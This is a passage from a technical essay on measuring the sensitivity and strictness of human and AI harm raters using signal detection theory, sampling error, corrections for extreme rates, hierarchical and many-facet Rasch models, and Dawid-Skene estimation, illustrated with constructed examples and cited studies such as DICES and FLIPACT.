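But the cancellation depends on the errors being independent. Raters and experts may overlook the same coded insult, or both label an innocent conversation about knives as harmful. Shared errors like these make the rater look more accurate than they are. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015), the reference test detects only half of the real cases. If a second test fails independently of the reference, its apparent hit rate is 80%, which is its true hit rate. If the two tests tend to fail on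 the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the apparent hit rate rises to 96%. Foody found that a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a respectable score when its errors matched those in a reference that was wrong 30% of the time.

Shared errors are a serious problem for the expert baseline, because experts who trained together are more likely to share mistakes with one another than with a crowd rater. An expert could have the same true hit and false-alarm rates as Rater A, but miss 60% of the harmful responses that the panel wrongly labels benign and flag 80% of the benign responses that the panel wrongly labels harmful. On the set with 10% harmful responses, the expert's c would be −0.24 and A's would be +0.13. A would seem more lenient than the expert by 0.36 (calculated from unrounded values), although they are equally strict. Leaving out the expert's vote removes the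 expert's own influence on the reference, but not the errors that the whole panel shares.

### Responses that divide the experts

Developers worried about faulty labels sometimes keep only the responses on which the experts agree. The remaining labels are probably more accurate, but the responses are also easier to judge. In the following constructed example, A and B judge the same 200 responses as before. The experts are unanimous on 140 and split on 60, and a majority vote determines the labels for those 60.

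| | Unanimously harmful (70) | Unanimously benign (70) | Split, majority harmful (30) | Split, majority benign (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 67 | 10 | 23 | 20 |
| Flagged by B | 60 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

Dropping the split responses raises d' from 1.81 to 2.79 for both raters, although neither has become better at the task. A flags 40 more responses than B in the full set, and 26 of those are split responses. A developer who dropped the split responses would therefore remove 30% of the set and nearly two thirds of the difference in how many responses the raters flag. The gap in c shrinks less, from 0.76 to 0.65, but it now describes how the raters treat easy cases, not the borderline ones where guidance matters most for a guardrail or reward model.

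The FDA warns that leaving out the difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use. For tests that sometimes return an unclear result, it suggests calculating performance twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. Analysts can do the same with responses that divide the experts. If all 60 count as harmful, A's c is +0.02, and if all 60 count as benign, it is −0.74. A therefore seems balanced or very strict depending on how these responses are counted, but A's c minus B's is −0.72 either way.

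The FDA advises against estimating accuracy from labels corrected by discrepant resolution, in which a senior expert re-examines only the responses on which the rater and the reference disagree. This method assumes that the rater and the reference are right whenever they agree. In the earlier example with a balanced set and 10% errors, A's d' was estimated at 1.35 with the faulty reference, below its true value of 1.81. Re-examining the disagreements would raise the estimate to 1.95, even if the senior expert never made a mistake. The corrected labels would be more accurate, but the estimate would now be too high. To avoid this, the senior expert should also review a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed.

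### Whether a gap is an error

The calculations about mistaken labels assumed that some responses are truly harmful, regardless of how the experts label them. A more basic objection to expert consensus is that it represents one of several perspectives on harm.

In the DICES data, the experts and the majority of raters disagreed on about a third of the conversations. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) argue in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* that this disagreement reflects different kinds of expertise. Experts know how an institution means its policies to work, including background it doesn't share with raters, while raters know from their own lives which remarks do harm. In one conversation, a user celebrating the Fourth of July asks the chatbot to choose a firework, and it says it likes the sound of a Catherine wheel. The experts called this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although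 the law on them differs between American states. A rater who labels this conversation safe may be good at recognising harm but not know the policy. Wang and colleagues also point out that the dataset contains nothing about the experts' backgrounds, so readers can't judge which harms the experts were well placed to notice.

Munir and colleagues extend the objection to data annotation generally. They call it a fallacy to treat annotators as noisy sensors whose differences are random error, and they find that projects rarely define what makes someone an expert. They cite research by Patton and colleagues on Twitter posts from Chicago, in which students consistently underestimated aggression and community members flagged more posts. Munir and colleagues attribute the extra flags to the community members' protective attitude towards their neighbourhoods, which in signal detection terms would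 be a lower criterion for flagging. Wang and colleagues, also citing Patton and colleagues, emphasise that community members recognised signs of gang activity that trained social work students had missed, which would indicate better discrimination. An analysis that used the students' labels as the reference would count the extra flags as false alarms in either case.

The same thing could happen to Rater A. If the experts missed 20% of the truly harmful responses in a balanced set but never labelled a benign one harmful, A's hit rate would still be 0.90, but A's apparent false-alarm rate would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. A's c would then be −0.51 instead of −0.38, and part of A's apparent strictness would be due to the experts' failure to recognize certain harms.

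The strength of the objection depends on what the raters were asked to do. Wang and colleagues borrow a distinction between tasks that ask for people's own opinions and tasks that ask them to apply a rule, and they note that safety rating has elements of both. If the question is whether a joke is demeaning, a rater from the group it targets may be a better authority than a policy specialist. But if raters have a written definition and skip some of its tests, as Berlin and Swanda's annotators did, they have made a mistake by the task's own standards rather than shown a different form of expertise.

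One can reply to the objection without claiming that the experts are right, by reporting a criterion shift as a relation between two standards: these raters flag more readily, or less readily, than these experts did under this policy. Similarly, when no accepted reference exists, the FDA recommends that researchers do the same arithmetic but call the results "agreement" rather than accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of dental research, likewise accepts experts' readings of X-rays as an adequate reference for whether a model finds what experts see, but not for whether it detects the disease. The reply is also compatible with *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, in which Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) decline to call any of the DICES labels correct.

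It succeeds only in part, because swapping the roles of rater and experts does not simply reverse the sign of c. Suppose the experts label 100 of 1,000 responses harmful, and B flags 70 of those and 90 of the rest. B's c is +0.38, so B looks lenient. If B's flags become the reference, the experts have flagged 70 of 160 "harmful" responses and 30 of 840 "benign" ones, which gives them a c of +0.98, so they look lenient too. Subtracting an expert baseline helps, because the rater and the expert are then compared with the same reference, but that reference still comes from experts. A fairer test would repeat the analysis with a consensus of other raters as the reference. If the rater were stricter than the experts both times, the finding would not depend on which group supplied the labels.

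Sensitivity is harder to defend as a measure because the model assumes that raters and experts place responses on the same scale of harmfulness, and differ only in how clearly they perceive it and where they draw the line. A rater who attends carefully to insults will have a low d' when judged against experts who attend to regulated goods, just as an inattentive rater would. Wang and colleagues found signs of such a difference. Raters and experts cited policy breaches about equally often but tended to cite them in different conversations, so moving the raters' criterion would not have made the two groups agree.

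Reporting a relation also does not settle which standard a dataset should follow, which developers have to decide before they train on it. Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest having experts supply the labels on current institutional policy and raters supply those on more general ideas of safety or on harms to particular social groups. An analyst could then measure criterion shifts separately for each type of question. A developer might correct a rater's threshold for policy breaches, where the institution is entitled to set the rule, and still treat the same rater's judgments of sexist remarks as evidence about harm.

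## Measuring one rater's criterion with limited and uneven data

Measuring criterion shifts separately for each type of question leaves fewer labels for each estimate. A rater who has judged 200 responses may have judged only 40 that concern policy breaches, and with 40 responses the hit and false-alarm rates depend considerably on chance. Each estimate of c therefore needs an uncertainty interval.

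### The standard error of c

Rater A flagged 90 of 100 harmful responses. On another 100 of the same kind, A might have flagged 86 or 94. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give a formula by Gourevitch and Galanter that converts this sampling error into a variance for d'. Since c is half the sum of z(H) and z(F) with the sign reversed, its variance is a quarter of that:

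Var(c) ≈ ¼ { H(1 − H) / [N_h φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N_b φ(z(F))²] }

N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign responses, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and c plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. For a rater with A's rates, the two terms inside the braces are 2.92/N_h and 1.74/N_b, which yields these calculated values:

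| Harmful responses | Benign responses | Standard error of c | 95% interval around c = −0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.24 | −0.85 to +0.09 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.15 | −0.68 to −0.08 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.11 | −0.59 to −0.17 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.20 | −0.77 to +0.01 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.19 | −0.76 to 0.00 |

With 20 responses of each kind, the interval includes zero, so we can't conclude from the labels that A's criterion differs from the midpoint. With 50 of each, the interval just excludes zero. In the last two rows, where harmful responses are rare, increasing the number of benign responses from 180 to 980 hardly narrows the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 harmful ones. A developer who samples responses from ordinary use, where harm is uncommon, could collect a thousand labels from one rater and still know little about that rater's criterion.

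A criterion shift is harder to establish than a nonzero c. If the typical expert has a c of −0.20, as in the constructed panel of six, A's shift is only −0.18. Even if the expert baseline were known exactly, A would need to judge about 140 responses of each kind for an interval around −0.18 to exclude zero. With that many responses, the interval would still include zero about half the time, because sampling error would push the estimate closer to zero. Detecting the shift four times out of five would take about 280 of each.

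The formula treats every response as an independent draw. Many safety sets contain several responses to one prompt, and a rater who misreads the prompt may get all of them wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger. The analyst can allow for this by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculating c from the responses to those prompts, repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same method works for the difference between two raters who judged the same responses, and it accounts for both having judged the same hard cases. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) provides free R code that computes the measures for each person, with bootstrap intervals.

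### Rates of 0 or 1

When a set contains few harmful or few harmless responses, a rater is more likely to flag all or none of that kind. With 20 harmful responses, rater A has a 12% chance of flagging them all. The hit rate H is then 1 and z(H) is infinite, so neither d' nor c can be calculated. Few people discriminate perfectly, so analysts usually attribute such a rate to chance and adjust it.

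The log-linear correction adds half a response to each of the four cells of the table of outcomes, which gives

H = (hits + 0.5) / (N_h + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (N_b + 1).

An older alternative changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N) respectively. If A flagged all 20 harmful responses and 6 of 20 benign ones, c would be −0.74 with the log-linear correction and −0.72 with the replacement rule. Both values make A look about twice as strict as the full 200 responses do, so the corrections make c finite but add no information to the data.

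In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) compared the two rules on simulated observers with known d' values. He varied d' from 0 to 3, the false-alarm rate from 5% to 95% and the number of trials from 20 to 400, with 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its errors always made d' too low. The replacement rule could make d' too high or too low. The bias grew rapidly as observers became readier to say yes. For an observer with a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the replacement rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 from 100 trials.

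Suero and colleagues prefer the replacement rule because it changes only the problematic rates. They also cite Kadlec's objection that Hautus simulated observers who were unrealistically ready to say yes. In harm rating, however, some raters do flag very readily, at least among automatic moderators such as the Llama model in *Safety-Flag*. Hautus's conditions are therefore relevant to raters suspected of strictness, and the log-linear rule is the safer default for them, although it understates extreme criteria. For example, a simulated rater with a d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95% has a true c of −2.14, but if that rater flags 20 of 20 harmful responses and 19 of 20 benign ones, the corrected c is −1.72.

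An analyst should apply the same rule to every rater in the comparison. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* measured doctors' readiness to refer patients urgently, using 24 written cases that warranted referral and 24 that did not. Some doctors had no hits or no false alarms, so the researchers added 0.5 to every doctor's cells, not just to the cells of doctors with a zero count. Otherwise, they could have calculated the criterion differently for two doctors who differed by a single referral.

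When an observed rate is exactly 0, the estimates of c and d' can depend heavily on the correction. The unmodified model in *FearCaut-Qwen* identified 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms on the other 28. With the log-linear correction, its false-alarm rate becomes 1.7%, its c is +1.35 and its d' is 1.52. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, recommend adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count, and adding 0.25 here would raise c to +1.49. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms on 28 safe buildings.

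In the study, strengthening a pattern of activity associated with fear inside the model lowered its criterion, c, by 1.52 and its discrimination, d', by 0.49. If the unmodified model's false-alarm rate was really 5%, its d' was about 1.05, almost the same as the 1.03 measured after the intervention, but c still fell by 1.28. It is therefore fairly secure that the model became more likely to call buildings unsafe, but not that it became worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

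Corrections also affect the standard error. Suero and colleagues tested three ways of estimating the variance with between 20 and 80 trials of each kind, repeating each of 72 conditions 100,000 times. Gourevitch and Galanter's formula sometimes greatly overestimated the variance. Suero and colleagues recommend Miller's method, which calculates the probability of each possible number of hits, converts each number to a z value and finds the variance of those values. For Rater A with 20 responses of each kind, both methods give a standard error of about 0.24. If A flagged all 20 harmful responses, the formula would give 0.33 and Miller's method 0.19. The lower figure is not very reassuring, because the corrected estimate varies little partly as a result of the replacement rule, which caps z(H) at 1.96 for 20 responses, however high the true value may be.

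### Estimating many raters together

Most projects have dozens of raters, some of whom label only a few responses. Pooling everyone's labels would provide enough data but distort the estimates. For example, pooling A's and B's labels gives a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, so d' appears to be 1.68, although each rater has a d' of 1.81. The pooled c is 0, which matches neither rater's c.

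A hierarchical model estimates each rater separately but lets the group inform the estimates. It starts from a regression that is equivalent to the equal-width signal detection model:

probability that rater j flags response i = Φ(−c_j + d'_j × x_i)

where x_i is +½ for a harmful response and −½ for a benign one. The model then assumes that the raters' criteria follow a normal distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates from all the labels at once. It treats the values of d' in the same way. A rater's estimated c becomes a compromise between their own labels and the group mean, and the weight on their own labels is approximately

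(spread of criteria)² / [(spread of criteria)² + (standard error)²].

Suppose the raters' criteria have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If A judged 20 responses of each kind, A's own labels get a weight of 0.61 and the estimate moves from −0.38 to −0.23. With 100 of each, the weight is 0.89 and the estimate is −0.34. Pulling estimates based on few labels towards the mean lowers the average error across the group, because many of the most extreme ones are extreme by chance.

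*Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* also analyzed its doctors' decisions with a regression, which needed no correction for missing hits or false alarms. The regression accounted for each doctor having made many decisions, and it estimated in one step how d' and c varied with the doctors' gender and experience and with two measures of their practice's performance. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* likewise argues for multilevel regression as an alternative to calculating each person's measures separately. In a study of harm raters, the regression could include each rater's training or working language. It could also give each response its own adjustment, since nearly all raters flag certain responses.

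Pulling estimates towards the mean can be unfair to individuals. A strict rater with few labels will seem less strict than an equally strict rater with many, so a supervisor who used the estimates to find the ten strictest raters would tend to pick those who had labelled more. The raters who share a mean also need to be reasonably similar. If half of them had training that made them stricter, a single mean would pull the estimates for both halves towards a value typical of neither. The mean is also based on other raters rather than experts, so if the whole crowd is strict, a more precise estimate of c will be no closer to the expert baseline.

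### The mix of responses

More labels reduce sampling error, but c still depends on which responses are in the set. In the earlier example, adding 100 obviously benign responses, none of which A flags, moved A's c from −0.38 to −0.12 and lowered its standard error from 0.11 to 0.10. The new 95% interval, −0.32 to +0.08, excludes the earlier value of c, even though A hasn't changed. The interval reflects only how much c would vary across samples with the same mix of responses.

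Adding 100 blatantly harmful responses, all of which A flags, would instead raise H to 0.95 and lower c to −0.56, making A look much stricter. The choice of easy cases in a test set can therefore move a rater's apparent criterion a long way in either direction.

Comparing raters on the same responses limits the distortion. The next table shows the results of adding the 100 obviously benign responses to A's set, B's set or both, assuming neither rater flags any of them.

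| Who receives the extra benign responses | A's c | B's c | A's c minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.38 | +0.38 | −0.76 |
| Both | −0.12 | +0.56 | −0.68 |
| Only A | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.50 |
| Only B | −0.38 | +0.56 | −0.94 |

The gap changes by 0.07 before rounding when both raters receive the extra responses, but by up to 0.26 when only one does, and no one could tell from the labels that the extra responses caused the change. A project too large for everyone to label everything can still compare raters by giving each of them the same block of perhaps 200 responses, half of them harmful, and estimating criteria from that block alone.

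A report should give c separately for borderline cases, even when the raters label the same set of responses. In the constructed example, the experts were unanimous on 140 responses and split on 60. A's c is −0.32 on the unanimous responses and −0.58 on the split ones, and B's values are the same with the opposite sign. The gap between the raters is therefore 0.65 on the unanimous responses and 1.16 on the split ones, which a single figure for the whole set would hide. Both raters' d' on the split responses is only 0.30, as expected when a bare majority decides the labels. The standard error of c there is about 0.17, so 60 split responses would be enough to show that A is strict on them, but too few to measure how strict very precisely.

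### What graded ratings add

Testing whether the harmful and benign curves are equally wide requires graded answers. Suppose that Rater A had chosen from four:

| A's answer | Harmful responses (100) | Benign responses (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly harmful | 68 | 6 |
| Probably harmful | 22 | 24 |
| Probably benign | 8 | 40 |
| Certainly benign | 2 | 30 |

Counting only "certainly harmful" as a flag gives a hit rate of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of 0.06. Adding "probably harmful" gives A's earlier rates of 0.90 and 0.30, and counting everything except "certainly benign" gives 0.98 and 0.70. Converting each rate with z and fitting a line through the three points gives a slope of about 0.76, which would mean that the harmful curve is about 1.3 times as wide as the benign one. But the standard error is roughly 0.16, so a slope of 1, which would mean equal widths, is still possible. Testing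 whether one rater's curves are equally wide requires several hundred responses or a hierarchical model that combines raters.

The choice of cut-off on the scale also greatly affects A's measured criterion. Calculated c is +0.54 at "certainly harmful", −0.38 at "probably harmful" and −1.29 at "probably benign". If a developer collects graded answers and later converts them to safe and unsafe, the cut-off they choose determines whether A is lenient or strict.

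Another reason Hautus recommends ratings is that they reduce the need for corrections. Trained observers learn to use every category, so few points on the curve have a rate of exactly 0 or 1. If a category is empty, the analyst can merge it with its neighbour instead of adding an artificial half response.

But people use scales differently. In *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of images paired with the prompts that produced them. Crowd raters scored each pair from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and five experts separately labelled it safe or unsafe under strict guidelines. On average, about four of the five experts agreed. The researchers assume that each rater has their own thresholds between the scores, so one person's 2 may correspond to another's 3. Some people might use only the ends of the scale, and others might give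 scores close to a single value.

To study such habits, they calculated, for each score, the share of pairs that the experts had labelled unsafe. If the scores mean what they should, this share rises as the score goes from 0 to 4. Among East Asian raters, it did not rise consistently between scores 1 and 3, although groups of these raters separated very harmful pairs from harmless ones about as well as other groups did. Latinx groups' scores also tracked the experts' labels less closely from one score to the next, but their overall separation was comparable. Because the comparison is with the experts' view of severity, these differences could reflect a different use of the numbers or a different view of harm. The analysis also used the most common score within each group and broke ties in favour of the more harmful score, which may have raised some groups' scores.

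Uneven use of the scale is less serious if the analyst fits a separate ROC curve to each rater, because thresholds in unusual places still give points on that rater's curve. If the analyst instead applies one cut-off to everyone, such as "2 or more counts as unsafe", a rater who seldom goes above 1 looks lenient, even though the same person might have flagged readily if asked a yes-or-no question. It is therefore worth collecting the yes-or-no judgment too, and estimating the criterion c from that.

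The wording of the scale also matters. The rater reports how sure they are that a response is harmful on a confidence scale, and how bad the harm is on a severity scale. A rater who is certain that a mild insult breaks the rules may still give it a 1 for severity. The insult is then far above the threshold on the confidence scale but near it on the severity scale, so a severity scale yields a proper ROC for harm labels only to the extent that the rater is more certain about worse harms.

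### Scoring the evidence by rule

Ratings still leave the strength of the evidence inside the rater's head. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* takes the opposite approach and computes the evidence for each item before anyone answers. Its test for language models, FLIPACT, asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice in a physical situation. Each situation is a whole number of steps away from normal, and each tool moves it a certain number of steps in one direction. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

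evidence = |distance before| − |distance after|.

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room, which it brings back to normal, and −2 in a dangerously wet room, which it makes worse. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3 in the dry room and +3 in the wet one. Answering each of the four questions requires knowing what the tool does and what the room needs. The right answer is "yes" only when the score is above zero, so it changes with the room.

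The full set has 1,880 questions, half with the answer "yes". Language models annotated the tools' properties, and the rule then computed every score and answer. For each model tested, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a × (evidence − τ)]).

The slope, a, measures the model's sensitivity, because a model that discriminates well switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as the evidence increases. The model's criterion, τ, is the evidence score at which the curve crosses one half. A positive τ means the model outputs "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

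This design addresses the problem with the obviously benign responses in A's set. On a graded scale, they would all sit at the low end, where the curve already predicts almost no flags, so adding more of them would barely change the curve's slope or crossing point.

The researchers tested 44 openly available models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. In a panel of 18 models, sensitivity correlated at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other tests of when to act, but not at all on the fourth. Twenty-one models that answered without step-by-step reasoning had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those were biased against answering "yes". Models of the same size could differ widely in their criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

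Part of the models' reluctance to act was a preference for answering "no". The researchers reversed the question for 16 models, asking for example whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. Once the researchers removed the effect of this preference, four models were close to neutral, but the other 12 were still reluctant. Human raters might have similar habits, and an easy way to check would be to ask some of them "Is this response safe?" instead of "Is this response harmful?"

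The criterion did not carry over well to the four other tests. Its correlation with c was close to zero on two of them, weak on a third and 0.51 on the last, where three models accounted for most of the relationship. The values of c depend on each test's mix of examples, which may explain the poor match, but a model's readiness to act may also differ between tasks. Until someone separates these explanations, a rater's criterion on one type of harm is weak evidence about their criterion on another.

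The logistic curve fits less well than the design intended. The models responded to the sign of the evidence but not to its size. Their median rate of saying "yes" was between 13% and 17% at all three negative scores and between 43% and 52% at all three positive ones, and a simple step predicted new answers as well as the curve did. In 9 of the 21 models the observed rate never reached one half, so their crossing points are extrapolations. The crossing point also follows c divided by d' almost exactly, so a model with poor sensitivity gets an exaggerated criterion. Because the constants in that relationship come from the average positive and negative scores in the question set, the crossing point still depends on the mix of questions when answers form a step. The researchers interpret it only by its sign and rank.

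Adapting the design to harm labels would first require a score for each response that doesn't come from the raters under study. A policy team could have annotators record how specific a set of instructions is, how severe the likely injury would be and whether the user has stated an intention to hurt someone, and then combine these by a fixed rule with zero at the policy's boundary. Harm has no natural scale, unlike moisture, so the team would have to judge how much severity should outweigh a lack of detail, and an error in the weights would shift every rater's crossing point. The score would therefore need the same check as FLIPACT's annotations, which were also imperfect. An outside model put only two thirds of the tools in the same band of strength, but simulated errors at that rate left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

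It would also need matched cases, such as the same answer about a medicine's lethal dose given to a nurse in one conversation and to someone who has threatened a relative in another. The rater would then have to read the context rather than rely on alarming words. The share of experts who flag each response would be an easier source of graded evidence. Five experts would give six levels, from zero flags to five, but the scale would include any errors the experts share.

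One person would take about 63 hours to answer 1,880 questions at two minutes each, the median time per conversation in DICES. A version for human raters would have to use far fewer questions, most of them near the policy's boundary, and fit the curves for all the raters together.

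## Estimating strictness when there are no expert labels

A dataset with tens of thousands of responses may have expert labels for only a few hundred, or for none. If several raters have judged the same responses, an analyst can still estimate which ones flag more readily by comparing them with one another. The methods come mostly from educational testing and medicine, and some can't distinguish a strict rater from a careless one.

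### The many-facet Rasch model

The Rasch model was built for exams, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Applied to yes-or-no harm labels, it separates the harmfulness of a response from the habits of the rater:

log [P(flag) / P(no flag)] = θ_i − α_j

θ_i is the harmfulness of response i and α_j is the severity of rater j. Both are in logits, the units of log-odds, so a difference of one logit multiplies the odds of a flag by about 2.7. When harmfulness equals severity, the rater is as likely to flag the response as not. Rater A's hit and false-alarm rates (0.90 and 0.30) and Rater B's (0.70 and 0.10) correspond to a severity gap of 1.35 logits, with B higher.

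"Severity" is a misleading word here, because a rater with higher severity is more lenient about harm. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that such a rater has a higher threshold and so is less likely to find hate speech in a comment. The reversal comes from exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks. On a harm scale, the same formula gives the highest severity to the people who flag least. The word keeps its exam meaning in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026), which applies the model to people's scores for the quality of AI-written summaries.

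Many projects ask several questions about each response and allow graded answers. The many-facet version of the model adds a term for each:

log [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the harmfulness of response n, δ_i is how hard it is to get a high answer on question i, and τ_k is the extra evidence that answer k requires compared with the answer below it.

In the model, every rater has the same discrimination. A change of one logit in harmfulness has the same effect on everyone's odds, and there is no term for differences in how clearly raters perceive harm. If all the raters judge the same responses, a rater's estimated severity therefore depends only on how many they flag. Someone who flagged six in ten responses without reading them would get the same severity estimate as Rater A.

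Carelessness can also make a rater seem either stricter or more lenient than they are. On a set where attentive raters flag 20% of the responses, a rater with the same threshold who labels a third of the responses by coin toss would flag 30% and seem strict. On a set where attentive raters flag 80%, the same rater would flag 70% and seem lenient.

Analysts look for careless raters with fit statistics, usually infit, which compares the size of a rater's departures from the model's predictions with the size expected under the model. An infit of 1 is a perfect fit, and higher values mean the ratings are less predictable. Analysts commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, or from 0.7 to 1.3 when a lot depends on the ratings. If the model predicts A's rates, the person who read nothing would have an infit of about 2.2 and would be easy to spot. But a rater who judged three quarters of the responses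 as A does, and flagged six in ten of the rest unread, would have an infit of 1.3. That is within the wider range, even though their d' would have fallen from 1.81 to 1.25.

A poor fit does not prove carelessness either. In *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic*, Aubin, St-Onge and Renaud (2018) simulated a clinical exam with 12 stations and 48 students. They biased some examiners by changing a share of their marks, then calculated how improbable each examiner's marks were. On average, their statistic detected 84% of the examiners who marked too low but only 31% of those who marked too high. The stations were fairly easy, so an extra fail probably stood out more than an extra pass. For the same reason, fit statistics with no severity term would probably detect over-flagging more often than under-flagging in a mostly benign set.

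### Hate speech and chatbot safety

The largest precedent for measuring harm raters this way is the hate speech scale in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and had 11,143 American crowd workers label them. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence, rather than only judging whether it was hate speech. The model combined the answers into one score per comment, on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide, and estimated each worker's severity at the same time.

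Each worker could label only a tiny part of the collection, so the researchers had to make the parts overlap. Each worker received 26 comments. Six came from a shared reference set that covered the whole range from supportive to genocidal, and the other 20 came in groups of four, distributed so that four workers saw each comment. The overlap linked every worker to every other, directly or through a chain of other workers. Without these links, the researchers couldn't have told whether a group with a high flag rate was strict or had received worse comments. Although each worker's severity was estimated from only 26 comments, the spread of severities was large compared with the estimation error (a reliability of 94%), partly because workers answered ten questions about each comment.

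Kennedy and colleagues reach the unusual conclusion that two raters with very different severities should give different answers about the same comment, so their disagreement is not a sign of bad data. Their model instead requires each rater to be consistent. The researchers also gave each rater's severity to the language model they trained on the labels, so that it could learn how a comment's text and a rater's severity together produce an answer.

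Their approach also removes some labellers. *Solidarity and strife after the Atlanta spa shootings* (Criss, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a later study that used the scale to track racist tweets, reports that the model led to the removal of 30% of the labellers as low quality. Many of them may have been clicking at random, but some may have had a consistent idea of hate speech that differed from the majority's, and fit statistics can't easily separate the two groups.

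Adjusting for rater severity can change a study's conclusions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed the scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries from 19 sources. After the adjustment, two systems trained with human feedback moved above all the other systems and the human-written summaries. But they fitted the model separately to each source, and each fit has its own zero point, so part of the new ranking may come from differences between those zero points.

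Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, applied the method to chatbot safety. They took a random subset of the DICES data, in which five raters had all judged the same 100 conversations, and analysed their answers ("no", "unsure" or "yes") to five broad safety questions plus the overall verdict. Severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, which means the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring answers were about 12 times greater for the rater at −0.83 than for the rater at 1.66. The paper calls the rater at −0.83 "most lenient" and the rater at 1.66 "most severe", but the first gave the most harm ratings and the second gave hardly any, so the labels are reversed as descriptions of how readily each rater flagged harm.

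Infit for the five raters ranged from 0.89 to 1.16, which Niu and colleagues take as evidence that the raters applied different standards consistently. That is plausible, and values so close to 1 make gross carelessness unlikely. Niu and colleagues also describe the top rater as detecting minimal harm, but the severity estimate doesn't show whether this person failed to notice harm or noticed it and thought it acceptable. Pairs of raters agreed exactly on between 28% and 63% of answers, which is consistent with either explanation.

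Another problem with the single severity figure is that the six ratings did not behave like measures of one underlying quality. After the model had accounted for general harmfulness, they tended to be slightly negatively related. A rater who was strict about bias and lenient about policy breaches could get a middling severity that describes neither tendency. The overall verdict, one of the six ratings, is also redundant because in DICES it follows from the answers to the other questions, so it was bound to come out as the easiest on which to record harm.

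*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) handles the same ambiguity by renaming the parameter. Its researchers fitted a Rasch model to hate labels, separately for posts about each of eight social groups. The model gives each annotator a score, which would be called "ability" in an exam. Because the researchers assumed no correct answers, they called it a "tendency" to detect hate speech relative to other participants. "Tendency" is the better word, but "detect" still implies that the posts a person labels hateful really are hateful. If all the annotators label the same posts, the score depends only on how many posts a person labels hateful, so labelling more of them hateful raises it, whether or not those labels are right.

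### Estimating true labels and error rates together

Dawid and Skene published a different method in 1979, for data from doctors who had each questioned the same patients. It estimates a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for every rater, assuming that each response belongs to one of two hidden classes, harmful or benign. An analyst who knew the classes could easily calculate H and F, and an analyst who knew H and F could work out the probable class of each response. The method starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

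1. Give each response a starting probability of being harmful, p_i, equal to the share of its raters who flagged it.
2. Estimate each rater's rates, counting a response with p_i = 0.8 as 80% of a harmful response and 20% of a benign one. H is the sum of p_i over the responses the rater flagged, divided by the sum of p_i over all those the rater judged. F is the same calculation with 1 − p_i. The average of p_i gives the prevalence, π.
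3. Recalculate each p_i. Start from the odds π / (1 − π), then multiply by H/F for every rater who flagged the response and by (1 − H)/(1 − F) for every rater who did not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 gives more weight to informative labels. A flag from Rater A multiplies the odds of harm by 3, while one from Rater B multiplies them by 7 because B seldom flags benign responses. When A doesn't flag a response, the odds fall to a seventh of their previous value, compared with a third for B.

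The table shows the method applied to Raters A, B and D. D's true rates are 0.74 and 0.26. The data are the labels the three raters would give on average to 100 harmful and 100 benign responses if they made their mistakes independently. The algorithm is not given any information about which responses are harmful.

| Pass | A's H and F | B's H and F | D's H and F | A's d' | A's c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
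| 1 | 0.87, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.24 | 1.55 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.32 | 0.68, 0.12 | 0.76, 0.24 | 1.66 | −0.36 |
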